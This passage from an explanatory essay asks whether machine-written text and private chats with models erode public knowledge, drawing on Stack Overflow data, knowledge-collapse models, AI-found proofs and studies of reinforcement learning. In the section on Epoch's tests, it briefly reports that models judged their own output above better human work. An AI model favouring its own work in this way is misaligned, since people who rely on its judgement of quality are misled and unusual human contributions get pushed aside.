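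The question "How do I convert a date from this calendar?" is more promising. Few pages on common date libraries will contain the calendar's name, so a search that requires that exact word excludes most of them, whether a person or a machine wrote them. An error message or function name can serve the same purpose. A neural retriever may still return general pages about dates, because it matches meaning and does not require the exact word. A programmer using a chatbot can ask it to search for the exact term and open the library's own documentation.

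How easily a search finds an answer also depends on where it is published. Documentation on a well-known site has a good chance of ranking highly, and AI text is less common there. But the only explanation of an unusual bug may be on somebody's personal page, among the least-linked sites, where AI text is most common and has grown fastest. A search engine that relies on links will put that page at a disadvantage, while one that relies more on text may let optimised articles push it out of the top ten, as happened to most of the original pages in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

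A programmer who finds an answer can usually run the code, which catches many wrong answers, whether a person or a model wrote them. Running the code doesn't show whether a better method exists on a page the search didn't return. That page is still online, so a more precise query or a change in ranking can bring it up, but search can't find a solution that its author never published.

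## Stack Overflow and the supply of new public knowledge

A programmer who solves an unusual problem in a private chat with a model may never write up the solution. If many people do this, the public record of rare knowledge could stop growing even if no developer trained a model on machine-written text. An obvious place to check is Stack Overflow, where programmers have asked and answered questions in public since 2008.

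### The fall in questions

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) tried to separate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow from a decline that had started years earlier. They compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China, so they used the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault. They also used two mathematics sites, because the free ChatGPT of the time was bad at advanced mathematics. Subtracting the change on these four sites from the change on Stack Overflow removes the effect of anything that influenced all five equally.

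In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of questions and answers posted on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to comparison sites, and by about 25% towards the end of that period. The average fall for questions alone was 10%, which chance could more easily explain. The researchers treat 25% as a lower bound because some people on the comparison sites also used ChatGPT.

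That comparison would no longer work, because capable models are now available in Russia and China and are good at mathematics. The raw counts have kept falling, though. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, took these from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
| --- | --- |
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
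| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions. Older months have had more time to lose some, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

AI did not cause all of the decline, since the number of questions had almost halved before ChatGPT existed. Many programmers blame the site's habit of closing beginners' questions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* adds that around 2020 developers began joining groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking was more relaxed. But the number of questions fell by about 7% a year from the peak to November 2022, and has fallen by about 71% a year since then. At the earlier rate, the site would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026.

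### Which questions disappeared

Most of the lost questions were probably not repeats of old ones, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates made up only about 3% of posts. They also found little sign that ChatGPT was mainly displacing poor or beginner posts in its first six months. Votes on posts barely changed. Posting fell by roughly a fifth among people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts, 15% among those with more, and only 8% among first-time posters.

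Some questions are new to the site but easy for a model to answer from documentation and similar questions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that these questions declined first. They used a language model to sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The labels are less reliable than those figures suggest. Four people labelled 324 questions by hand but all agreed on only 124, and the researchers used those clear cases to check the model. However, the code in the questions also became more complex, which supports the trend.

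Rare topics also gained share, but the number of questions about them may still have fallen because the total shrank so much. If the Python proportions held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, while basic ones fell from about 37,000 to under 300.

The least common fifth of Python topics, which included particular testing and data-processing tools, initially accounted for about 8% of Python questions. By December 2025, the whole site was receiving under 4% of the questions it had received in November 2022. Unless Python held up much better than the rest of the site, questions on these rare topics must have fallen by more than half, even if every remaining Python question was about them. Han and colleagues found that Python declined more than less common languages did. All 30 languages in their study lost questions,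 and the popular ones tended to lose them faster.

People are still somewhat more likely to ask in public about things that models know less well, but they ask far less than they used to. Nobody has counted how many of the unasked questions would have drawn an answer that exists nowhere else, so we don't know how much new knowledge has been lost.

### Where the solutions go now

Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the company's head of community says those who predict its demise are mistaking a change in how people access knowledge for the disappearance of that knowledge. This is fair for the old answers. Many developers now regard the site as an archive, according to ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it*. But an archive won't contain an explanation of a library that came out last month, or a warning that an old answer stopped working in the latest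 version.

People now tend to ask about such things in private chats. Cornelißen points out that five colleagues may ask their agents the same question and get five slightly different answers, none with a date or a later comment that it no longer works.

When programmers ask a model instead of a forum, the company that runs the model may still have the chat. If an agent ran the code, the log can be more informative than a forum post because it may include the error message, the failed attempts and the version that finally passed. Where users and their employers allow it, the company could train its next model on these logs and recover some of the knowledge that forums used to supply. The main weakness is that fewer people check the answers. Strangers can vote down a forum answer or correct it years later, but a chat usually has one reader, who may stop as soon as the program seems to work.

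Even a good log helps only the company that holds it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this gives the leading developers data that new competitors cannot get. Search engines cannot index the log, and other programmers can learn what it contains only through the model's later answers.

*Coding Alone?* suggests that discussion has not simply moved from Stack Overflow to public comment threads on GitHub. It tracked individual developers on GitHub and found that their output has become less closely tied to their participation in public reviews, comments and mentions. Contact with new people and other projects declined less than other kinds of participation.

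### Why better advice can reduce public knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu and colleagues model mathematically how this could get worse over time. One of their examples is an engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer benefits from fixing their own system, but a public write-up mostly benefits other people.

In the simplest version of the model, a person succeeds only by getting right both general knowledge, such as how a library handles time zones, and knowledge specific to their situation, such as where their own program calls that library. The chance of success is the chance of getting the general part right times the chance of getting the specific part right. The two are therefore complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is good.

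Effort improves a person's specific knowledge and also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. People ignore this second effect when they decide how hard to work, because their contribution is too small to affect their own success.

Suppose a programmer has a 90% chance of getting the general part right, and effort raises the chance of getting the specific part right from 50% to 80%. All numbers in this example and the next are invented. Effort then raises the chance of success from 45% to 72%, a gain of 27 percentage points. Now suppose an AI gives advice that raises the chance for the specific part to 75% without effort and 85% with it. Effort now adds only 9 points, and many people will decide it isn't worth the trouble. If public knowledge then deteriorates until the programmer gets the general part right only half the time, the gain shrinks to 5 points, and even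 fewer people will make the effort.

Public knowledge does deteriorate without new contributions, because the world changes. Let *X* be its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, so a higher *X* means smaller errors. The next period's precision is

1/(Σ² + 1/(*X* + *λNe*)),

where *e* is each person's effort, *N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *λ* is how much a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes in one period. Effort raises the precision, and change lowers it.

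The table applies the model's equations to one set of invented constants. Errors follow a bell curve, and a part is right if its error is no larger than 1. The specific part has precision 1 + 5*e* + *τ*, where *e* is effort and *τ* is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Effort lowers the payoff by *e*^1.2/1.2, Σ² is 0.25 and *λN* is 75.

| Specific part right without effort | Success when the AI arrives | General part right in the long run | Success in the long run |
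| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68% (no AI) | 73% | 92% | 73% |
| 78% | 75% | 88% | 72% |
| 84% | 78% | 72% | 61% |
| 89% | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Better advice always helps at first, because people still have the general knowledge that earlier effort built up. With the weakest AI, people are better off even in the long run, since the effort they save is worth more than the one point of success they lose. With the next weakest AI, they end up worse off than with no AI.

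The accuracy threshold lies between the last two rows, where advice alone gets the specific part right a little over 85% of the time. Just below the threshold, the general part is still right about half the time in the long run, but just above it, public knowledge eventually falls to zero and good advice about the specific part becomes useless. The fall is slow enough that, in the last row, the general part is still right about half the time ten periods after the AI arrives.

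Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a sudden collapse of this kind can happen only if people's effort responds very strongly to its return. The elasticity of effort must be above 4, which means that a 10% fall in the return on a little more effort makes people cut their effort by more than a third. The example uses an elasticity of 5. Below 4, public knowledge still shrinks as the advice improves, but there is no tipping point.

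Better pooling has the opposite effect. If twice as many people share what they learn, long-run success in the third row rises from 61% to 71%. Everyone draws on more contributions, and because better general knowledge makes their own effort more worthwhile, they also contribute more. Pooling moves the threshold much less. In the example, doubling the number of people raises it only from about 85% to 87%, and the paper proves that in very large communities the accuracy *τ* at the threshold grows only with the logarithm of their size.

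MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, lists public forums, open repositories and internet search as forms of pooling. Stack Overflow, as a public forum, was therefore part of *N* in the model. The model keeps *N* fixed, but a forum that loses users also becomes worse at pooling what its remaining users know, so the model may understate the damage.

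Acemoglu and colleagues derive a policy of deliberately making AI advice less accurate. Regulators would suppress the advice until public knowledge recovered, then permanently cap its accuracy. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer places more blame on markets, which he says reward private prediction and underpay the work of checking and sharing knowledge. He wants public institutions that reward verification, which in the model's terms would strengthen the pooling of knowledge without making the AI less accurate.

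### Contributions that don't depend on private benefit

The zero in the table depends on the assumption that people contribute general knowledge only as a by-product of solving their own problems. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities have older experts whose main work is to preserve and pass on what others need to know. She compares them to grandmothers, who keep working to help younger relatives, according to the anthropological research she cites. AI advice does not remove these experts' reason to contribute. In programming, the maintainers who write a library's documentation seem to fit this description.

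In the last row, suppose a group of experts makes a small contribution of this kind, adding a fixed amount each period equal to about 3% of what the whole community added before the AI arrived. In the long run, the general part is then right 68% of the time instead of never, and success settles at 60%, still well below the 73% without AI. Robbins's objection therefore rules out total collapse but not a serious loss.

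Evidence from Stack Overflow weakens the objection a little. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, users with more than 100 earlier posts also posted less, and they cut back on answers more than on questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people visit the site. Losing readers may therefore discourage even experts who don't need the answers themselves. However, frequent posters are only a rough stand-in for the senior experts Robbins has in mind.

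AI that discovers things itself could provide the same kind of floor. Acemoglu and colleagues add such an AI in an extension of their basic model and prove that public knowledge then never reaches zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it. They think AI-made knowledge is most reliable where a machine can check it, as in games and formal proofs. Machines can check much of programming too. For example, an agent can call an undocumented function with different inputs and work out what it does. But if this happens in a private chat and nobody publishes the result, the next programmer's agent has to work it out again.

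### Which assumptions the Stack Overflow data supports

The site's history fits the first step of the model well. People contributed less once they could get good advice privately, and the drop was largest for easy questions and popular languages, where the advice was probably best. A 2023 survey adds weak support. ChatGPT users were 2.7% less likely than otherwise similar developers to contribute to Stack Overflow every week. The survey mostly reached people still active on the site, so it probably missed many who had left.

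The data is much weaker evidence about effort. In the model, people who rely on AI learn less and therefore have less to share. But a programmer can work hard on a problem, learn a lot and not post about it. The 99% fall in the number of questions therefore does not show that learning has fallen nearly as much, or that its elasticity is above 4.

The assumption that AI advises only on the specific part fits Stack Overflow badly, because many basic questions there were about general matters, such as how to write a loop, and those were among the first to disappear. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an AI that improves the pooling of general knowledge. They find that public knowledge still dwindles to nothing as advice becomes extremely accurate if pooling improves slowly enough in comparison, but nobody has measured whether it does.

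The model also treats the accuracy of AI advice as fixed, and people in it fail because they lack the general knowledge to use that advice. Claim 5 instead predicts that language models will answer rare questions worse as people publish less. Stack Overflow's question counts cannot test either prediction, since they do not measure how well programmers or language models perform afterwards.

### When the AI learns from opinions it has shaped

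Retraining itself is the subject of a second model, which Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) present in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. Each person starts with one independent piece of evidence about an unknown number. In every round, people average their opinion with those of the people they listen to. An AI also averages everyone's opinions and mixes the result with its own previous output:

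new output = *ρ* × previous output + (1 − *ρ*) × average of current opinions.

A low *ρ* means fast updating. People then give the AI's output some weight in their next opinion, so the AI learns from opinions it has already influenced. Eventually everybody agrees. Ideally, this consensus would give each person's original evidence equal weight, and the researchers measure how far the actual consensus is from that ideal.

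Social groups distort the result even without AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 people belong to a majority and 100 to a minority, and that any two people are five times as likely to be linked if they belong to the same group. The majority has 67% of the evidence, but the model's equations give that evidence 76% of the weight, because members of the majority keep hearing the same views from each other. The next table shows the weight of the majority's evidence after adding an AI that trains equally on everyone.

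| Who relies on the AI | AI keeps almost none of its previous output | AI keeps 99% of its previous output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both groups, giving it half the weight | 70% | 67% |
| The minority almost entirely, the majority hardly at all | 82% | 68% |

The fast AI improves on 76% in one case and makes things worse in the other, while the slow AI comes close to the ideal in both. The slow AI's output stays near the first average it took, when people's opinions still rested on independent evidence. The fast AI keeps replacing that average with opinions that people have passed around and that it helped form. Slow updating thus has a similar effect to keeping the original stories in the experiments on accumulated data.

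The paper's main theorem generalises this to a variety of social networks and patterns of reliance, because a developer cannot know exactly which ones apply. If updating is faster than a certain threshold, practically no choice of training weights improves learning across all of them. If it is slower, a range of choices does.

Slow updating does no harm in this model, because the unknown number never changes and nobody receives new evidence after the start. In programming, a language model that updated slowly would soon recommend functions that no longer exist. The theorem therefore supports preserving independent evidence, such as code and answers written before people relied on language models, but it is a poor guide to how often developers should retrain them.

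Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. They assume two topics and two groups, where each group has first-hand evidence on only one topic. Each local AI covers one topic and trains only on the beliefs of the group informed about it, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. They prove that local AIs improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI, even when the AIs update quickly. Replacing the local AIs with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the global AI mixes informed opinions with uninformed ones and sends the result back to everyone.

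A programming equivalent might be an AI that learns about Erlang only from people who use Erlang. This requires knowing who has first-hand knowledge, which is easy for a programming language but hard for an obscure bug. The contrast with a global AI is also sharper in the model than in practice. The model's global AI gives everyone a single average, whereas a language model can draw mainly on Erlang programmers' writing when a question mentions Erlang, as long as those programmers still publish some of what they know.

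## What follows for questions nobody has answered

Claim 5 is that rare knowledge disappears, so models answer unusual and new questions worse. Questions can be unusual in three ways, and the loop would affect each differently:

- Rare answers exist somewhere, but few documents contain them. How to convert a date from the obsolete calendar is an example.
- New combinations are answers that nobody has published, but that someone could reach by putting known methods together in the right way.
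- Unrecorded facts are things nobody has written down yet, such as how a library released last week handles damaged input.

If models are repeatedly retrained on machine-written text, they should gradually lose rare answers, because that text mostly repeats common ones. They should also stick to familiar methods and miss new combinations. Retraining has no direct effect on unrecorded facts, since they are not in any corpus. Models can learn these facts only if somebody discovers and publishes them, or if the models investigate for themselves.

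### Rare answers, from memory and by searching

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) compared models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned the people, places or things named in the question as well as those named in the answer. Models did better on questions with more relevant documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents.

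This supports the first half of claim 5 less than it seems to. As machine-written text accumulates, documents about a rare library become a smaller share of the corpus, but their number doesn't fall. Within one corpus, a topic with ten times as many documents also has ten times the share, so comparing topics cannot show whether the number or the share matters. A growing corpus does little harm if the number matters, but it erodes knowledge of rare facts if the share does.

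Models have grown a lot since 2022, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a February 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, reports that larger models still fail on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge, though they do better on average. Surveys mostly describe older models, so the best current ones may do better. Code has the same problem. *CoLoTa* (2025), a dataset of questions that require common-sense reasoning about obscure subjects, cites an earlier finding that models with advanced coding skills did considerably worse on categories that were rare in the data.

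Models can now search for what they don't remember. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model retrieved documents made it less dependent on what it had seen in training. Suppose a search finds the right page with probability *s*, the model uses that page correctly with probability *r*, and without the page it answers correctly from memory with probability *m*. It then answers correctly with probability

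*sr* + (1 − *s*)*m*.

The table uses invented values, with *r* fixed at 90%.

| Chance that the search finds the page | Right from memory | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 76% |
| 80% | 10% | 74% |
| 40% | 20% | 48% |
| 40% | 10% | 42% |

When the search usually works, halving the model's memory lowers the overall success rate by only two points, while halving the search's success rate lowers it by 28. So if a model can search, machine-written pages that crowd rare pages out of the results could do more damage than retraining. The formula treats memory and search as independent, which is too optimistic because a model that has forgotten a library's name will also write worse queries for it.

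### The exponential time hypothesis

In October 2026, models at two companies settled a question about computation that had been open since 1999. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, explains the puzzle with switches. Each rule lists three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its listed position. The puzzle is to determine whether any setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. Each additional switch doubles the number of possible settings, so ten switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can be turned into this puzzle.

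Researchers have found ways to avoid trying every setting. The record in August 2026 was roughly 1.307ⁿ steps for *n* switches, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems. With 100 switches, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰, but each new switch still multiplies the work by 1.307. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that this kind of growth is unavoidable because there is some constant *c* above zero for which every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. If the hypothesis is true, researchers might lower 1.307 further, but they could never get it arbitrarily close to 1.

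*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's refutation. Ignoring a much smaller factor, the new algorithm takes 2^(*kn* log log *n* / √(log *n*)) steps, where *k* is a constant. The exponent divided by *n* approaches zero as *n* grows, so for any *c* > 0 the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps once there are enough switches.

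The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 for 65,536 switches and 1/2 for 2²⁵⁶ switches. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (switches and rules). No computer could store an input that large, so the result changes what people know about computation but doesn't make any real program faster.

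The AI did most of the creative work. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found the core of Anthropic's version on October 16 with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Impagliazzo, quoted by 许, called OpenAI's first version "completely unreadable". He, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams helped prepare a clearer one, and other researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

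The sources don't show how much of the solution combined known methods. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, on subjects from satisfiability to octonions, which are numbers with eight components. That suggests the proof draws on distant fields, although papers also cite work they don't use. Either way, the answer was not in the training corpus. Many papers that probably were in it started from the hypothesis, and a model that could only repeat the usual position would have started from it too.

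### Connecting towns as cheaply as possible

A second result concerns the problem of finding a minimum spanning tree. Suppose engineers know the price of each of *m* possible cables between towns. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that links all the towns. Any method has to look at every price, so no method can be faster than linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to *m*.

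In 1995, Karger, Klein and Tarjan published a method for finding minimum spanning trees that takes linear time on average but relies on random choices. The fastest proven method without random choices had been Chazelle's, published in 2000, which takes longer by a factor that stays below five for any network people could build. In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports in a post, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

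The literature, and so a model's training corpus, may have contained a linear-time method for more than twenty years without a proof that it was that fast. In 2002, Pettie and Ramachandran published a method that makes no random choices and proved that no other could beat it by more than a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast it was. If the new algorithm uses prices only by comparing them, as the open problem required, then their method must take linear time too.

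### How a check helps a model get beyond its corpus

Because a model builds answers in steps, it can reach an answer that its corpus doesn't contain. Suppose a proof requires ten unusual steps, and the model proposes each one correctly 10% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right in one attempt is one in ten billion. If a check can confirm each step separately, the model needs about ten attempts per step, or about 100 in total. Each step may resemble something in the corpus, even though nobody has combined them before.

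Real proofs are harder than this because a step can be valid without bringing the proof closer to its goal. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies only whether each step follows from earlier ones. The model itself has to estimate whether a step helps, and it sometimes has to abandon a long line of reasoning.

The check also has to be very reliable. If one candidate proof in a million is right, a reviewer who accepts one wrong proof in a thousand lets through about 1,000 wrong proofs for every right one. A sound proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so the model can make millions of attempts without leaving people to sort the right proof from wrong ones. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation and found the statement correct, though it uses a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to disprove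 the hypothesis.

A reliable way to check answers does not make an AI likely to find them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) points out that OpenAI's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have attempted more than 3,700. The day after the release, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) noted that only some of the proofs had been checked in Lean and that hardly any human had yet understood any of them.

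Some problems may also need kinds of ideas that models don't produce. In early November, Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that he still expected this of P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of that question. Aaronson says researchers have considered the conjecture a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. P versus NP remains open, so Fortnow could still be right, but the range of problems that seem out of reach has shrunk quickly.

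These discoveries refute a strong form of claim 5, in which models trained on a web full of machine text can only return common answers. They don't prove that machine text did no harm, because nobody has compared these models with equally capable ones trained without it. In this part of mathematics, the published proofs also add new knowledge to the public record, and later models can learn from it.

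Some rare programming knowledge is replaceable in the same way. If no model could reproduce the library for the obsolete calendar, an agent could still write a new one from the calendar's rules and test it against a published table of converted dates. But the agent would need a historical record to learn that one region adopted the calendar ten years late, because that fact doesn't follow from the rules.

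### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Models that search for solutions have usually been trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. If it only does the latter, it could make rare solutions harder to find.

Much of the dispute is about pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Researchers don't know *p*, so they draw *n* attempts, count the *c* that succeed, and calculate

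1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all failures.

A model can improve at *k* = 1 and get worse at large *k*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before reinforcement learning a model solves 20 of 100 problems on 50% of its attempts, another 60 on 1% of its attempts, and the remaining 20 on none. Afterwards, it solves 40 problems on 90% of its attempts and never solves the other 60.

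| Attempts per problem | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.6% | 36% |
| 8 | 24.6% | 40% |
| 64 | 48.5% | 40% |
| 256 | 75.4% | 40% |

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found crossings like this one in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better than the models they started from when given few attempts, but worse when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training of the time mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. One objection is that a model can guess a numerical answer if it tries often enough. This is much less likely in programming, where the answer has to pass a set of tests.

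Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and took measures to keep its outputs from narrowing too early. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. On others, mostly in mathematics, further training improved results at large *k* only slightly or made them worse, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

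The two results are compatible because the teams trained different models for different lengths of time. Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as an ability. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has only about a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256, so a researcher will usually see no successes. Training that raises the success rate to one in two may only have strengthened an existing ability, but for someone who can make only ten attempts, the model has gained a new one.

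Search's reliance on variety matters more for claim 5. In the example with ten steps, suppose training has narrowed the model so that it proposes the right step 1% of the time instead of 10%. With a check after each step, the expected number of attempts rises from 100 to 1,000, which may still be feasible. If the only check is at the end, it rises from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰. A good check can therefore make up for some narrowing, with more attempts, but it can't recover a step that the model never proposes.

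### Research tasks that no program can grade

Much useful work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, so high scores can be misleading about real jobs. Epoch's staff instead judge the models by the standards they apply to people. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and the two leading models scored 65% on average.

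*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six newer models. None met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

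GPT-6.2 Astra is also the model that Khanna, Putterman and Song credit with the main ideas for their algorithm. The lack of an automatic check for research plans probably explains part of the contrast. When a proof fails a check, the model can try something else, but no such check identifies a dull research plan. A research plan also requires knowing what colleagues have already tried and which results readers would care about, and much of that may be unwritten. In addition, three mathematicians chose to publish the spanning tree result because it was good, while Epoch graded whatever the models produced.

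Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Developers who have no automatic check may use a model's judgement to choose data for retraining. This would tend to exclude the unusual human work that could have made the next model's output more varied.

The Epoch results are weak evidence for the loop itself, because a model trained only on people's work could also reuse ideas. Eleven tasks at one organisation are also a small sample, and scores are changing fast. Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the lead in the October round with 65%, and its successor averaged about 82% in November, though these scores are comparable only if Epoch graded both rounds the same way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), which introduces another Epoch test, also reports early evidence that AI can't yet automate AI research.

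Some of the reliance on first attempts may be easy to correct. In the DivAlgo experiments, repeatedly asking one model for a different algorithm doubled the variety of its programs, and a user could ask for several research plans in the same way. But somebody would still have to choose among the plans, which takes an expert's time if there is no quick way to check them.

### Facts that nobody has recorded

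Retraining can't help with the behaviour of a library released last week, but an agent can often install the library and try it. If a programmer asks whether the new version accepts 30 February as a date, the agent can find out by running one line of code. It doesn't need to have read about the behaviour, so a narrow corpus or poor search results won't affect the answer.

Other facts take much longer to discover. A library might return wrong dates only after three weeks of heavy use, or only on one type of processor. The people who run it in those conditions will notice first. If they resolve the bug in a private chat and post nothing, the next programmer will need another three weeks to discover it.

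A model may still recommend the library, based on an older version without the fault. Suppose people turn that answer into 90 articles, while ten users publish accounts of the fault. If a later model is trained on all 100 documents, its training data contains nine recommendations for every warning. The 90 articles are weak evidence because they all repeat one model's mistake. A quick test would have exposed the error, and many more user reports could have outweighed it, but neither exists in this case.

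The table applies these two conditions to four questions about date libraries.

| Question | Can a program check the answer cheaply? | Are people publishing new evidence? | Threat from the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How do I convert a date from the obsolete calendar? | Yes, against published tables | Hardly any | Low, as long as the tables remain easy to find |
| Does last week's release accept 30 February? | Yes, by running it | Not needed | Low |
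| Which popular library will be easier to maintain for ten years? | No | Yes, from its many users | Moderate |
| Does a little-used library fail after weeks of heavy use? | No | No | High |

The loop therefore threatens new questions most when nobody can easily check the answer and nobody is publishing fresh data. Many questions about security, long-term reliability and the choice between designs come close to meeting both conditions. The threat to a question can also shrink. If one of the ten users works out which input causes the fault and publishes a short program that triggers it, anyone, including a developer running automatic tests, can check the claim in seconds.
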